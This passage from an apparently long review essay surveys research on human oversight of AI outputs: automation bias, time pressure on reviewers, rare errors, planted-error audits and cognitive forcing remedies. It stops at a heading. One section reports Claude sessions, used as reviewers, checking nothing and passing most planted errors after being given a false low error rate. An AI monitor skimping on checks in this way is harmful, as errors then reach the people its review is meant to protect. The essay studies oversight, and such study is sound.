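The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

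The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to recommend applicants. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality among its inputs. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left both characteristics out.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had the generic system, a third the fair one and a third no AI. The researchers showed participants which characteristics their system favoured, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

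In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The generic system introduced a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to favour the groups they preferred.

Overseers agreed with the AI 55 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time if they had picked one of the two applicants at random. The advice therefore had a fairly weak effect on any one choice, but the effect was consistently in the same direction over thousands of choices. An organisation that saw an override rate of 45 per cent might well conclude that its overseers were vigilant, even though their overrides did not remove the system's discrimination.

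In University of Washington research, recruiters followed biased AI hiring recommendations 90 per cent of the time (Norton, 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). This rate isn't directly comparable with those from other experiments, because it depends on how often people would have made the same choice without the AI.

After the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from among the participants and held small workshops with them. The paper reports that these professionals generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging the organisation's norms, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, and wanted clearer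 guidance on when to override it. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the whole sample, but their comments suggest an explanation other than automation bias.

Participants may have been applying a different standard from the one the researchers intended. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately (about 91 per cent against 85, though the researchers did not check this on separate data). A recruiter who wants whoever will do best for the company has a reason to follow the generic system, even after a warning about discrimination, and making her more suspicious of computers wouldn't change what she is looking for.

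### Rejecting advice that is right

People also reject automated advice that they would do better to follow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this *algorithm aversion* in 2015, after finding that people avoided algorithms once they had seen them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Agreeing or disagreeing with an AI system isn't by itself evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has information that the system lacks should sometimes overrule it.

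Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average, whereas extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated their own evidence and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. Two readers of the same image often make mistakes for the same reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. A radiologist can therefore give too little weight to a prediction that contradicts her and still become too confident when a prediction agrees with her.

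A 2024 trial of language models had a similar result. The participants were 26 attending physicians and 24 residents (doctors still in training) in family, internal or emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a model scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access therefore missed most of the benefit the model could have given them, at least on written cases that contained all the relevant facts.

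A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to Medical Economics, working together improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made results significantly worse than leaving the AI unsupervised.

For a reviewer who can only accept or correct an AI's output, automation bias can't explain that second finding. Accepting a wrong output leaves the result exactly as the AI made it. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *H* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *F* of the right ones, she changes the accuracy by

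*pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

With *p* = 10 per cent, *H* = 60 per cent and *F* = 5 per cent, accuracy rises by 1.5 points. If *F* is 10 per cent instead, accuracy falls by 3 points, although the reviewer catches as many errors as before. A reviewer makes a good system less accurate only by overturning right answers. As with the thousand referral letters, she may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

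The average result of so many experiments is a poor guide to any particular kind of review. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, attributes the variation in results to interacting factors, including people's professional expertise, their knowledge of AI, the work needed to verify an answer and the complexity of any explanation. In later research, Goulas and colleagues found significant deference among teachers who were confident with technology, but only when the AI was too harsh, and Agarwal and colleagues found that experts gave AI too little weight.

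### Trust, effort or good sense

People may accept wrong advice for three main reasons. They may trust the system more than its record justifies. They may want to avoid the work of checking or objecting. Or they may be relying sensibly on a system that is usually right, like the doctor who follows the software at odds of 3 to 1.

Sensible reliance on AI advice can look bad in an experiment because researchers plant so many errors in it. Suppose people get 70 per cent of cases right without advice, 90 per cent with right advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. Advice then helps them overall as long as less than 40 per cent of it is wrong. If half is wrong, as in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial, they get 65 per cent of cases right, which is worse than they would do alone. If only a tenth is wrong, the same reliance gets them to 85 per cent.

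People should rely on an AI less as evidence of its errors builds up, but often they don't adjust enough. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart recordings, few participants spontaneously reported that the AI was getting worse. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment its writers ran in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions British child welfare experts who did correct erroneous advice, so the failure isn't universal.

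The typing box in Beck and colleagues' experiment changed only the work involved in objecting, so its effect is evidence that people defer to AI to save effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that users have less reason to make an effort as an AI system becomes more accurate, so a better system could lead to worse decisions overall. He tested this theory in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

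The teachers probably deferred too much to the AI label, even though they said they thought less of the algorithm than of a colleague. Saving effort is a weaker explanation for their behaviour, because they only needed to count ticks. Sensible reliance on the AI doesn't explain it well either, because the evidence for the right mark was in front of them.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

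| Change | If people trust too much | If people are saving effort | If people rely sensibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel human advice as AI advice, with the same stated accuracy | They follow it more | No change | No change |
| Make the advice quicker to check | Little change | They check more and accept fewer errors | Little change if they were already checking |
| Tell them truthfully that errors have become more common | They adjust too little | They check more if the extra errors justify the work | They reduce the weight they give it by the right amount |

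More than one explanation may be true of the same person, and skipping a check can be sensible if it would take more effort than the errors it would catch justify. Researchers would therefore need to state how accurate the advice is, how much harm each mistake does and how long checking takes, and include a group without advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used the design in the first row of the table to study how 372 Danish family doctors assessed possible urinary infections before and after seeing a diagnostic result. The result was equally accurate for everyone, but some doctors saw it presented as an AI prediction and others as a common dipstick test. Because each doctor gave a verdict before seeing the result, researchers can measure how far the result changed the verdict and compare that with how far it should have.

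## Evidence on time pressure, workload and rare errors

A reviewer who gives an AI system's advice the right weight can still miss errors because she has too little time to look for them. For years, a family practice could keep the same written instruction to check that letters are clinically correct while its doctors' checks became shallower.

### How a standard gives way

A hurried doctor may consult less evidence. For example, she may stop ringing the pharmacy about doses for frail patients and only compare the letter with the record. The change would be visible in a log of the files she opened and the calls she made.

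She may also need more evidence before she objects. She notices that 10 mg of bisoprolol is a lot for this patient, but lets it pass because a query would take ten minutes. In the signal detection model, her threshold has risen. The practice could detect this by measuring how often she flags letters it already knows to be right or wrong. A fall in her total number of flags wouldn't be enough to show it, because the letters may have improved.

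The doctor may instead answer an easier question than the one in her instructions, such as whether doctors commonly prescribe 10 mg rather than whether it is right for this patient. The practice could test for this by planting some letters with an ordinary dose that is wrong for the patient and others with an unusual dose that a specialist intended. A doctor who passes the ordinary doses and stops the unusual ones is judging how common a dose is.

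### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Some of the best evidence on review time comes from patent examination, a job that did not involve checking AI. Examiners at the US Patent Office decide whether an invention meets the legal requirements for a patent, including that it is new and not obvious. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writing to the applicant and answering the applicant's arguments.

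The patent office sets an examiner's hours per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. In the field of artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14, although the legal standard is the same at every grade.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these cuts as a natural experiment. It compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, across more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012.

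| Measure | Average in the data | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Same change, with separate estimates for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45.4% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of prior art in granted patents that the examiner found | 54.6% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
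| US patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44.2% | – | −7.0 points |

The figures for prior art suggest that examiners searched less. As examiners rose through the grades, rejections for lack of novelty levelled off while rejections for obviousness fell, which suggests that some examiners were also checking only whether an invention was new. That is easier to assess. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with a single earlier document that covers it, but to show that it is obvious, she usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have done so. Examiners may still have asked whether inventions were obvious, but run out of time before they could prove it.

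The comparison with Europe and Japan covers inventions whose owners applied in all three places. The foreign offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so Frakes and Wasserman use those offices' decisions as a rough guide to what American examiners would have decided with more time. Average quality fell when the extra patents were included, so they must have been weaker than the usual ones, although this doesn't prove that each was invalid.

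Several facts suggest that the shorter hours caused these changes. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners didn't just receive better inventions. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether applicants had already filed in Europe and Japan, which an examiner can't influence, and found no meaningful change with the examiner's grade. Higher pay is an unlikely cause because grant rates did not keep climbing with pay rises that didn't change examiners' hours.

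Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again among examiners who stayed in the same grade. At GS-14, the rate in an examiner's ninth year and beyond was over five points lower than when she entered the grade. If examiners had merely grown more lenient with age, the rate should have kept rising between promotions. In the lower grades, however, the pattern is based on examiners who waited longer than usual for promotion.

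Reduced supervision is the most serious rival explanation. The last two promotions give examiners authority to sign off some or all of their own work, so they could have become careless because nobody was checking it. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman add that the most time-consuming kind of rejection fell the most, but this is weaker evidence, since a careless examiner would probably also drop the hardest work first. The falls in grant rates between promotions are better evidence, because supervision could explain them only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again.

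Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every patent examiner had as much time per application as a junior examiner at grade GS-7, the patent office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. At recent volumes, that would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Patent examiners with less time were more likely to approve applications. The law treats an application as valid until the examiner gives reasons against it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to approve it. A notice granting a patent also needs almost no justification. Many AI review screens similarly make approval easier, because reviewers can accept an output with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

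### Time limits in the laboratory

Experimenters can set both the time limit and the AI's errors. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and for some there was a second-best medicine that was acceptable but treated fewer symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

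In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers and a suggested 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI's recommendation at once, some answered before seeing it and could then revise, some had no AI, and others had a random mixture of these conditions. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a mark for accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
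|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% | 73% | 50% | 44% |

"Poor advice" here means a wrong or second-best recommendation. Among people who saw the advice first, the timers significantly increased how often they followed it. A second-best medicine was especially easy to accept by mistake, because someone in a hurry could confirm that it was allowed and forget to check whether it was the best.

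The same people lost only three points of accuracy, compared with 15 for those without AI, so relying on the AI was a fairly good way to cope with time pressure. But they also worked faster, taking 41 seconds per alien instead of 76. At those speeds, a person would follow poor advice about three times in an untimed session and about seven times in a timed one. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would see little change, even though the number of bad prescriptions had more than doubled.

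An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. When people saw the advice first, they did not rely on poor advice significantly more with timers (56 per cent) than without them (51 per cent). One reason may be that people kept their hurried habits after the timers were switched off. If reviewers do the same, they may not return to careful checking as soon as a busy period ends.

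*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) directly measured how much evidence people consulted. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images for guns and knives by moving a small window across each picture, with either five or ten seconds per bag. For half the experiment, they first saw the verdict of an automated aid that was right 85 per cent of the time.

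People searching images of bags for weapons were 90.4 per cent accurate with ten seconds and 83.7 per cent accurate with five. With less time, sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and the threshold for reporting a weapon rose from −0.24 to −0.05. When there was no weapon, people with five seconds uncovered less of the image before giving up. They were also 4.8 percentage points less accurate when a weapon lay outside the quarter of the image where most weapons appeared, but location didn't affect accuracy for people with ten seconds. The threshold may have risen partly because the experimenters counted running out of time as a verdict that the bag was safe.

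Time pressure did not make these people depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the participants had little reason to depend on it, since they were more accurate without it (88.3 per cent) than with it (86.3 per cent). Earlier experiments also used tighter time limits. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, for example, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task were more likely to depend on an automated aid when they were short of time.

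Relying more on an automated aid can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did. The paper's own results suggest that time pressure has this benefit only when targets are hard to find.

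Time pressure can make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving people less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise it usually reduced reliance.

Hurried people may settle for whichever answer takes the least work, which would explain all of these results. That answer is the AI's when the advice comes first, their own when they have already committed to one, and approval when silence counts as approval. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation, but it suggests that an organisation should check what happens by default on its review screen before predicting the effect of a heavier workload.

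### Why rare errors get through

Half the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon, and two-fifths of the advice about aliens was poor, but a reviewer of a good AI system may see an error only once a week. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually cite a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues. It is a concern in airport security and cancer screening, where nearly every image is harmless. Naito applies this to AI outputs, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

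Some of this is sensible. *Counting the Bandages* gives a model of how long a reviewer should check. Suppose a share *p* of letters contain an error, and the time needed to find an error varies, with an average of *t* minutes. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that a letter still contains an undiscovered error is *p*e^(−*V*/*t*). If a missed error costs *m* minutes of later work and repairing one now costs *r*, another minute of checking is worthwhile until that chance falls to

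*p*\* = *t*/(*m* − *r*).

The best checking time is therefore *t* ln(*p*/*p*\*), or zero if *p* is already below *p*\*.

With *t* = 5, *m* = 600 and *r* = 10, *p*\* is about 0.85 per cent. The doctor should spend about 12 minutes on each letter if 10 per cent are wrong, and 50 seconds if 1 per cent are. Either way, 0.85 per cent of letters go out with an error. Better software saves her time, but it doesn't make the letters she sends any safer until its error rate drops below *p*\*. If she believes the rate is 1 per cent when it is 10 per cent, she stops after 50 seconds and lets through errors in 8.5 per cent of letters.

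That model assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the ones the upgrade removed. They may well be harder, since developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong, 40 of them obviously and 10 subtly. A doctor's suspicion averages 0 for correct letters, 0.75 for subtle errors and 2.5 for obvious errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the doctor's threshold for flagging letters wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones, it will catch about 36 of the obvious errors and 3 of the subtle ones.

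If an upgrade then removes every obvious error, she catches 3 of the 10 errors that remain. Her catch rate falls from 77 per cent to 30, although she is working exactly as before. She now queries 33 correct letters for every error she finds, instead of two or three, which gives her a good reason to object less. If she raises her threshold until she flags only 2 per cent of correct letters, she will catch just one of the ten errors. Patients are still better off, because about 9 wrong letters go out instead of the 11 before the upgrade, but most of the benefit of removing 40 errors is lost.

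The practice may also misjudge how rare errors are. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe, which are the ones their reviewers catch. If 50 letters in 1,000 are wrong and the doctors catch 39, the recorded error rate is 3.9 per cent. If they catch only 20 because their workload is heavier, the recorded rate falls to 2 per cent, even though the software is no better. A manager who mistakes this for progress might cut review time further.

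People watching for rare events also tend to become less attentive over a long shift, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Naito allows for this by letting a team's effective review capacity fall below its maximum when people are tired or overloaded. To measure the decline, a practice could plant similar errors early and late in a shift and compare how many the doctors catch. A daily average would hide the difference. The aliens experiment was too short to provide much evidence about this effect.

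### Reviewers told the wrong error rate

*Counting the Bandages* also reports an experiment on how a false idea of the error rate affects reviewers. The reviewers were again sessions of the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 rather than people. Each checked a short brief with nine figures from company filings, and 12 of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure, an error rate of 30 per cent.

When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3 per cent, the model looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let through 9 of the 12 wrong figures. The whole effect came from consulting less evidence. In every version of this test, the model corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

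The model had some justification, because 3 per cent is below the 4.5 per cent at which its instructions made a full check worthwhile. The experiment therefore shows how badly a false claim about the error rate can mislead a reviewer that follows its instructions, but it isn't good evidence of a bias towards trusting AI. Another version of the prompt warned the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews that used it, the model described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

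This is direct evidence for organisations that use one AI model to check another, though it comes from a single model, the errors were planted, and the time penalties were written into the prompt. It is much weaker evidence about people. Few doctors know the penalty for a missed error in minutes, and people may make partial checks where this model nearly always looked up everything or nothing. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment also overestimated their AI system's accuracy, but they could judge each heart recording for themselves. The model experiment also doesn't test the low-prevalence effect, because the part that varied the true error rate had no wrong briefs at 2 per cent and only one at 5 per cent.

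### What carries over from work without AI

The patent result probably applies best to offices where approval is the default and a reviewer must search for a reason to object. A benefits officer who has to write a justification for overruling an AI recommendation is in much the same position as a patent examiner. Halving her time should make her approve more recommendations, and the additional approvals should be worse than average.

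The size of the effect is much less certain. Examiners went from many hours per application to about half as many, whereas a doctor may go from six minutes to ninety seconds. Examiners also had no machine's verdict to rely on. In the aliens experiment, AI advice prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by the timers, so cutting review time might do less harm when the AI is good, though it could do more harm when the AI is wrong about the same cases that people find difficult.

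Luggage screeners know what a gun looks like, but a person reviewing AI-written text often doesn't know what form an error will take, so looking at more of the page may help her less than looking at more of a bag helps a screener. The mix of bags also changes slowly, while an AI system's error rate can change suddenly when its developer updates it, leaving reviewers with habits that suited the previous version. An organisation could measure how time affects its own reviewers by randomly giving them more time for some outputs than for others, with the same kinds of planted error in both groups.

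## Experiments on ways to improve review

Giving reviewers more time is expensive, so researchers have also tried cheaper remedies. They have changed the standard reviewers apply, the order in which reviewers see material, the information on the screen, the incentives, and the help available from colleagues or other AI systems.

A change to the review process can make reviewers catch more wrong outputs simply by making them object more often. A useful trial therefore also counts the correct outputs they reject and measures how long they take. Few trials have measured all three, and most have used members of the public rather than professional reviewers.

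### Rubrics, checklists and examples

Clearer standards ought to help, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules. But very few trials have tested this directly by giving only some reviewers of AI outputs a rubric, a checklist or worked examples. So it is not yet known whether a checklist makes reviewers overlook problems it doesn't mention.

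The closest evidence comes from an AI grader. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested rubric criteria that researchers wrote for particular kinds of medical error. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria to 500 ordinary AI answers to health questions and 1,921 answers with planted errors. It often detected several kinds of error when the rubric included criteria for them.

A criterion can have a high detection rate without being useful. If a grader applied one to 80 per cent of faulty answers and 75 per cent of sound ones, it would hardly separate good answers from bad. The researchers concluded that their criterion for failing to seek information was unsuitable for this reason. A family practice that adds a line to its doctors' checklist should likewise try it on good letters as well as bad ones. For three kinds of error, including wrong treatments and missed contraindications, more than half of the faulty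 answers also met a criterion for some other error.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If an AI's answer influences how a reviewer interprets the evidence, one possible remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other gave it afterwards.

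| Measure | Own judgment first | AI assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment right in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Right answer when asked to confirm or change the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top two rows compare people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment with people who had, and show that the assessment strongly influenced people, improving some answers and worsening others. Only the bottom row tests the remedy of having people judge first, and the difference there is not statistically significant. People who judged first did well until they saw the wrong assessment, and then many gave up a correct answer.

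Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people hedge. Counting how often reviewers agree with an AI would not show this effect.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. Again, the benefit was in that initial judgment. An organisation could preserve the benefit by recording the initial judgment and sending any case where it conflicts with the AI's assessment to a second person.

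### Other ways to make reviewers think

Asking people for an answer first is one *cognitive forcing function*, a device that makes them think before accepting the AI's suggestion. Another is making them wait for the suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared such devices with ordinary AI explanations. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

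| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing devices more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still did much worse than they would have without the AI. The devices also did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing device and 72 per cent with an explanation.

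On these figures, forcing devices raise accuracy by about 19 points when the AI's advice is wrong and lower it by about 5 when the advice is right. They would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it were wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. This calculation is rough because the difference over all meals was small and not significant. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that forcing devices reduce reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. The devices may still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

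The devices don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an earlier study of 373 people in which three of the devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people low in "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, too, when the AI's advice was wrong, the forcing devices significantly improved the complete answer (ingredient and replacement) only among people who scored high on this trait.

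Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether such a device works. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one on doctors diagnosing written cases without AI. The doctors believed it helped, but O'Sullivan and Schofield found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective devices frustrating or cumbersome. An office that introduces such a device should expect staff to look for ways round it.

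### Explanations, confidence scores and sources

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the idea that people defer partly to save work. They have little reason to read an explanation as long as the original problem.

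Giving people only part of an explanation seems to be less useful than giving them all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw partial explanations than when they saw none, but full explanations reduced that reliance further. In both tasks, a person can quickly check an answer against an explanation, so the result may not apply to an uncertain diagnosis.

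How an AI's reliability is described also matters. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some people how often a medical AI was right and others how often it was wrong. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but emphasising the risk of error did more to protect people from the AI's biases.

*Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. One experiment varied what participants learned before the task, and the other varied how the screen presented the information. The study used signal detection theory to analyse how well participants spotted errors. Both changes significantly affected error detection, so an organisation should test its briefing as well as its screen.

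In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, AI recommendations lowered people's threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. The threshold fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, which designers often add to make people more careful. It also fell between the training and the test among people who saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation.

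People who explored the evidence without a recommendation largely avoided this drop, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but didn't prevent the change in threshold, so an employer can't assume that experienced staff will avoid it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of ways to show reviewers an AI's work. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and given a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest and its verdicts were right only about 60 per cent of the time.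 Nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's work, and a tenth group had no help.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
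| The same, with a confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases for the sentence | No significant change | No significant change |

The search results with quotations were the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, and the only one that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences. A likely reason is that reviewers can check the sentence against a quotation instead of just agreeing with a verdict. The quotations aren't fully independent of the AI, since it chose them and could have left out a source that contradicts the sentence.

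By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent over the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. A display that helps new staff may therefore need to change as they improve.

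### Planted errors and required reasons

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. These rates correspond to a signal detection sensitivity of about 1.1 and a threshold of about 0.7. The experts caught 55 per cent of errors four points from the correct rating but only 29 per cent of those two points away.

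The experts rarely revised their own ratings, even when they recognised a problem with the AI's. A test with planted errors should therefore record the reviewer's final decision as well as any objection, because a doctor who notices a wrong dose but signs the letter anyway hasn't protected the patient.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a doctor catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent. The practice would need to combine results over several months before comparing her with a colleague.

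Planting more errors would make the measurement more precise, but it could change the behaviour the practice is trying to measure. In the earlier example with 5 wrong letters in 1,000, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, the doctor's best threshold is 1.57 and she catches about one of the five. If the practice adds 20 planted errors and she treats them as seriously as real ones, her best threshold falls to 0.49. She catches three of the five real errors, but she queries about 106 correct letters instead of 10. By the practice's weighting, the 96 extra queries do more than twice as much harm as catching two more errors does good. It is therefore safer to plant errors occasionally to measure review than to plant them constantly to encourage objections.

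Another proposal is to require a reason for approval as well as rejection. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer figures when they had to type in a correction, which suggests that making only one choice take extra work pushes people towards the other. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists asking for reasons for acceptance or rejection among the methods that have reduced overreliance on AI. Neither result comes from a direct test of equal requirements for both choices in routine review. Busy reviewers could easily paste the same reason into every approval. A specific question, such as "Which source confirms the dose?", would at least produce an answer that someone could check.

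Feedback may improve review less than managers expect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people learned the right answer after every statement. They were still badly overconfident, and 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Everyone in the experiment received feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback helped.

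### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can correct the first reviewer's mistakes if the two make different ones. In Jain and colleagues' first round, individuals judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly. The majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was correct for 80.6 per cent.

If five people were each right 75.1 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that people tended to misjudge the same sentences. Majority voting also took several times as much labour. A practice could reduce the extra work by asking for a second opinion only on letters that mention dangerous drugs or when the doctor disagrees with the AI.

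Second reviewers also need to work separately. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a study of AI-generated video advertisements in which an AI judge pointed out possible faults to human reviewers. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57 per cent of scenes when the AI's findings were on the screen. Two weeks later, the same person reviewed the same advertisements without the findings and marked the product as wrong in 19 per cent of scenes.

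The findings also brought this reviewer's rate of objections much closer to other people's. Everyone had seen the same suggestions, so the closer rates don't necessarily show improved consistency. Two reviewers who use the same AI assistant can't be counted as giving two independent opinions.

### AI help for the reviewer

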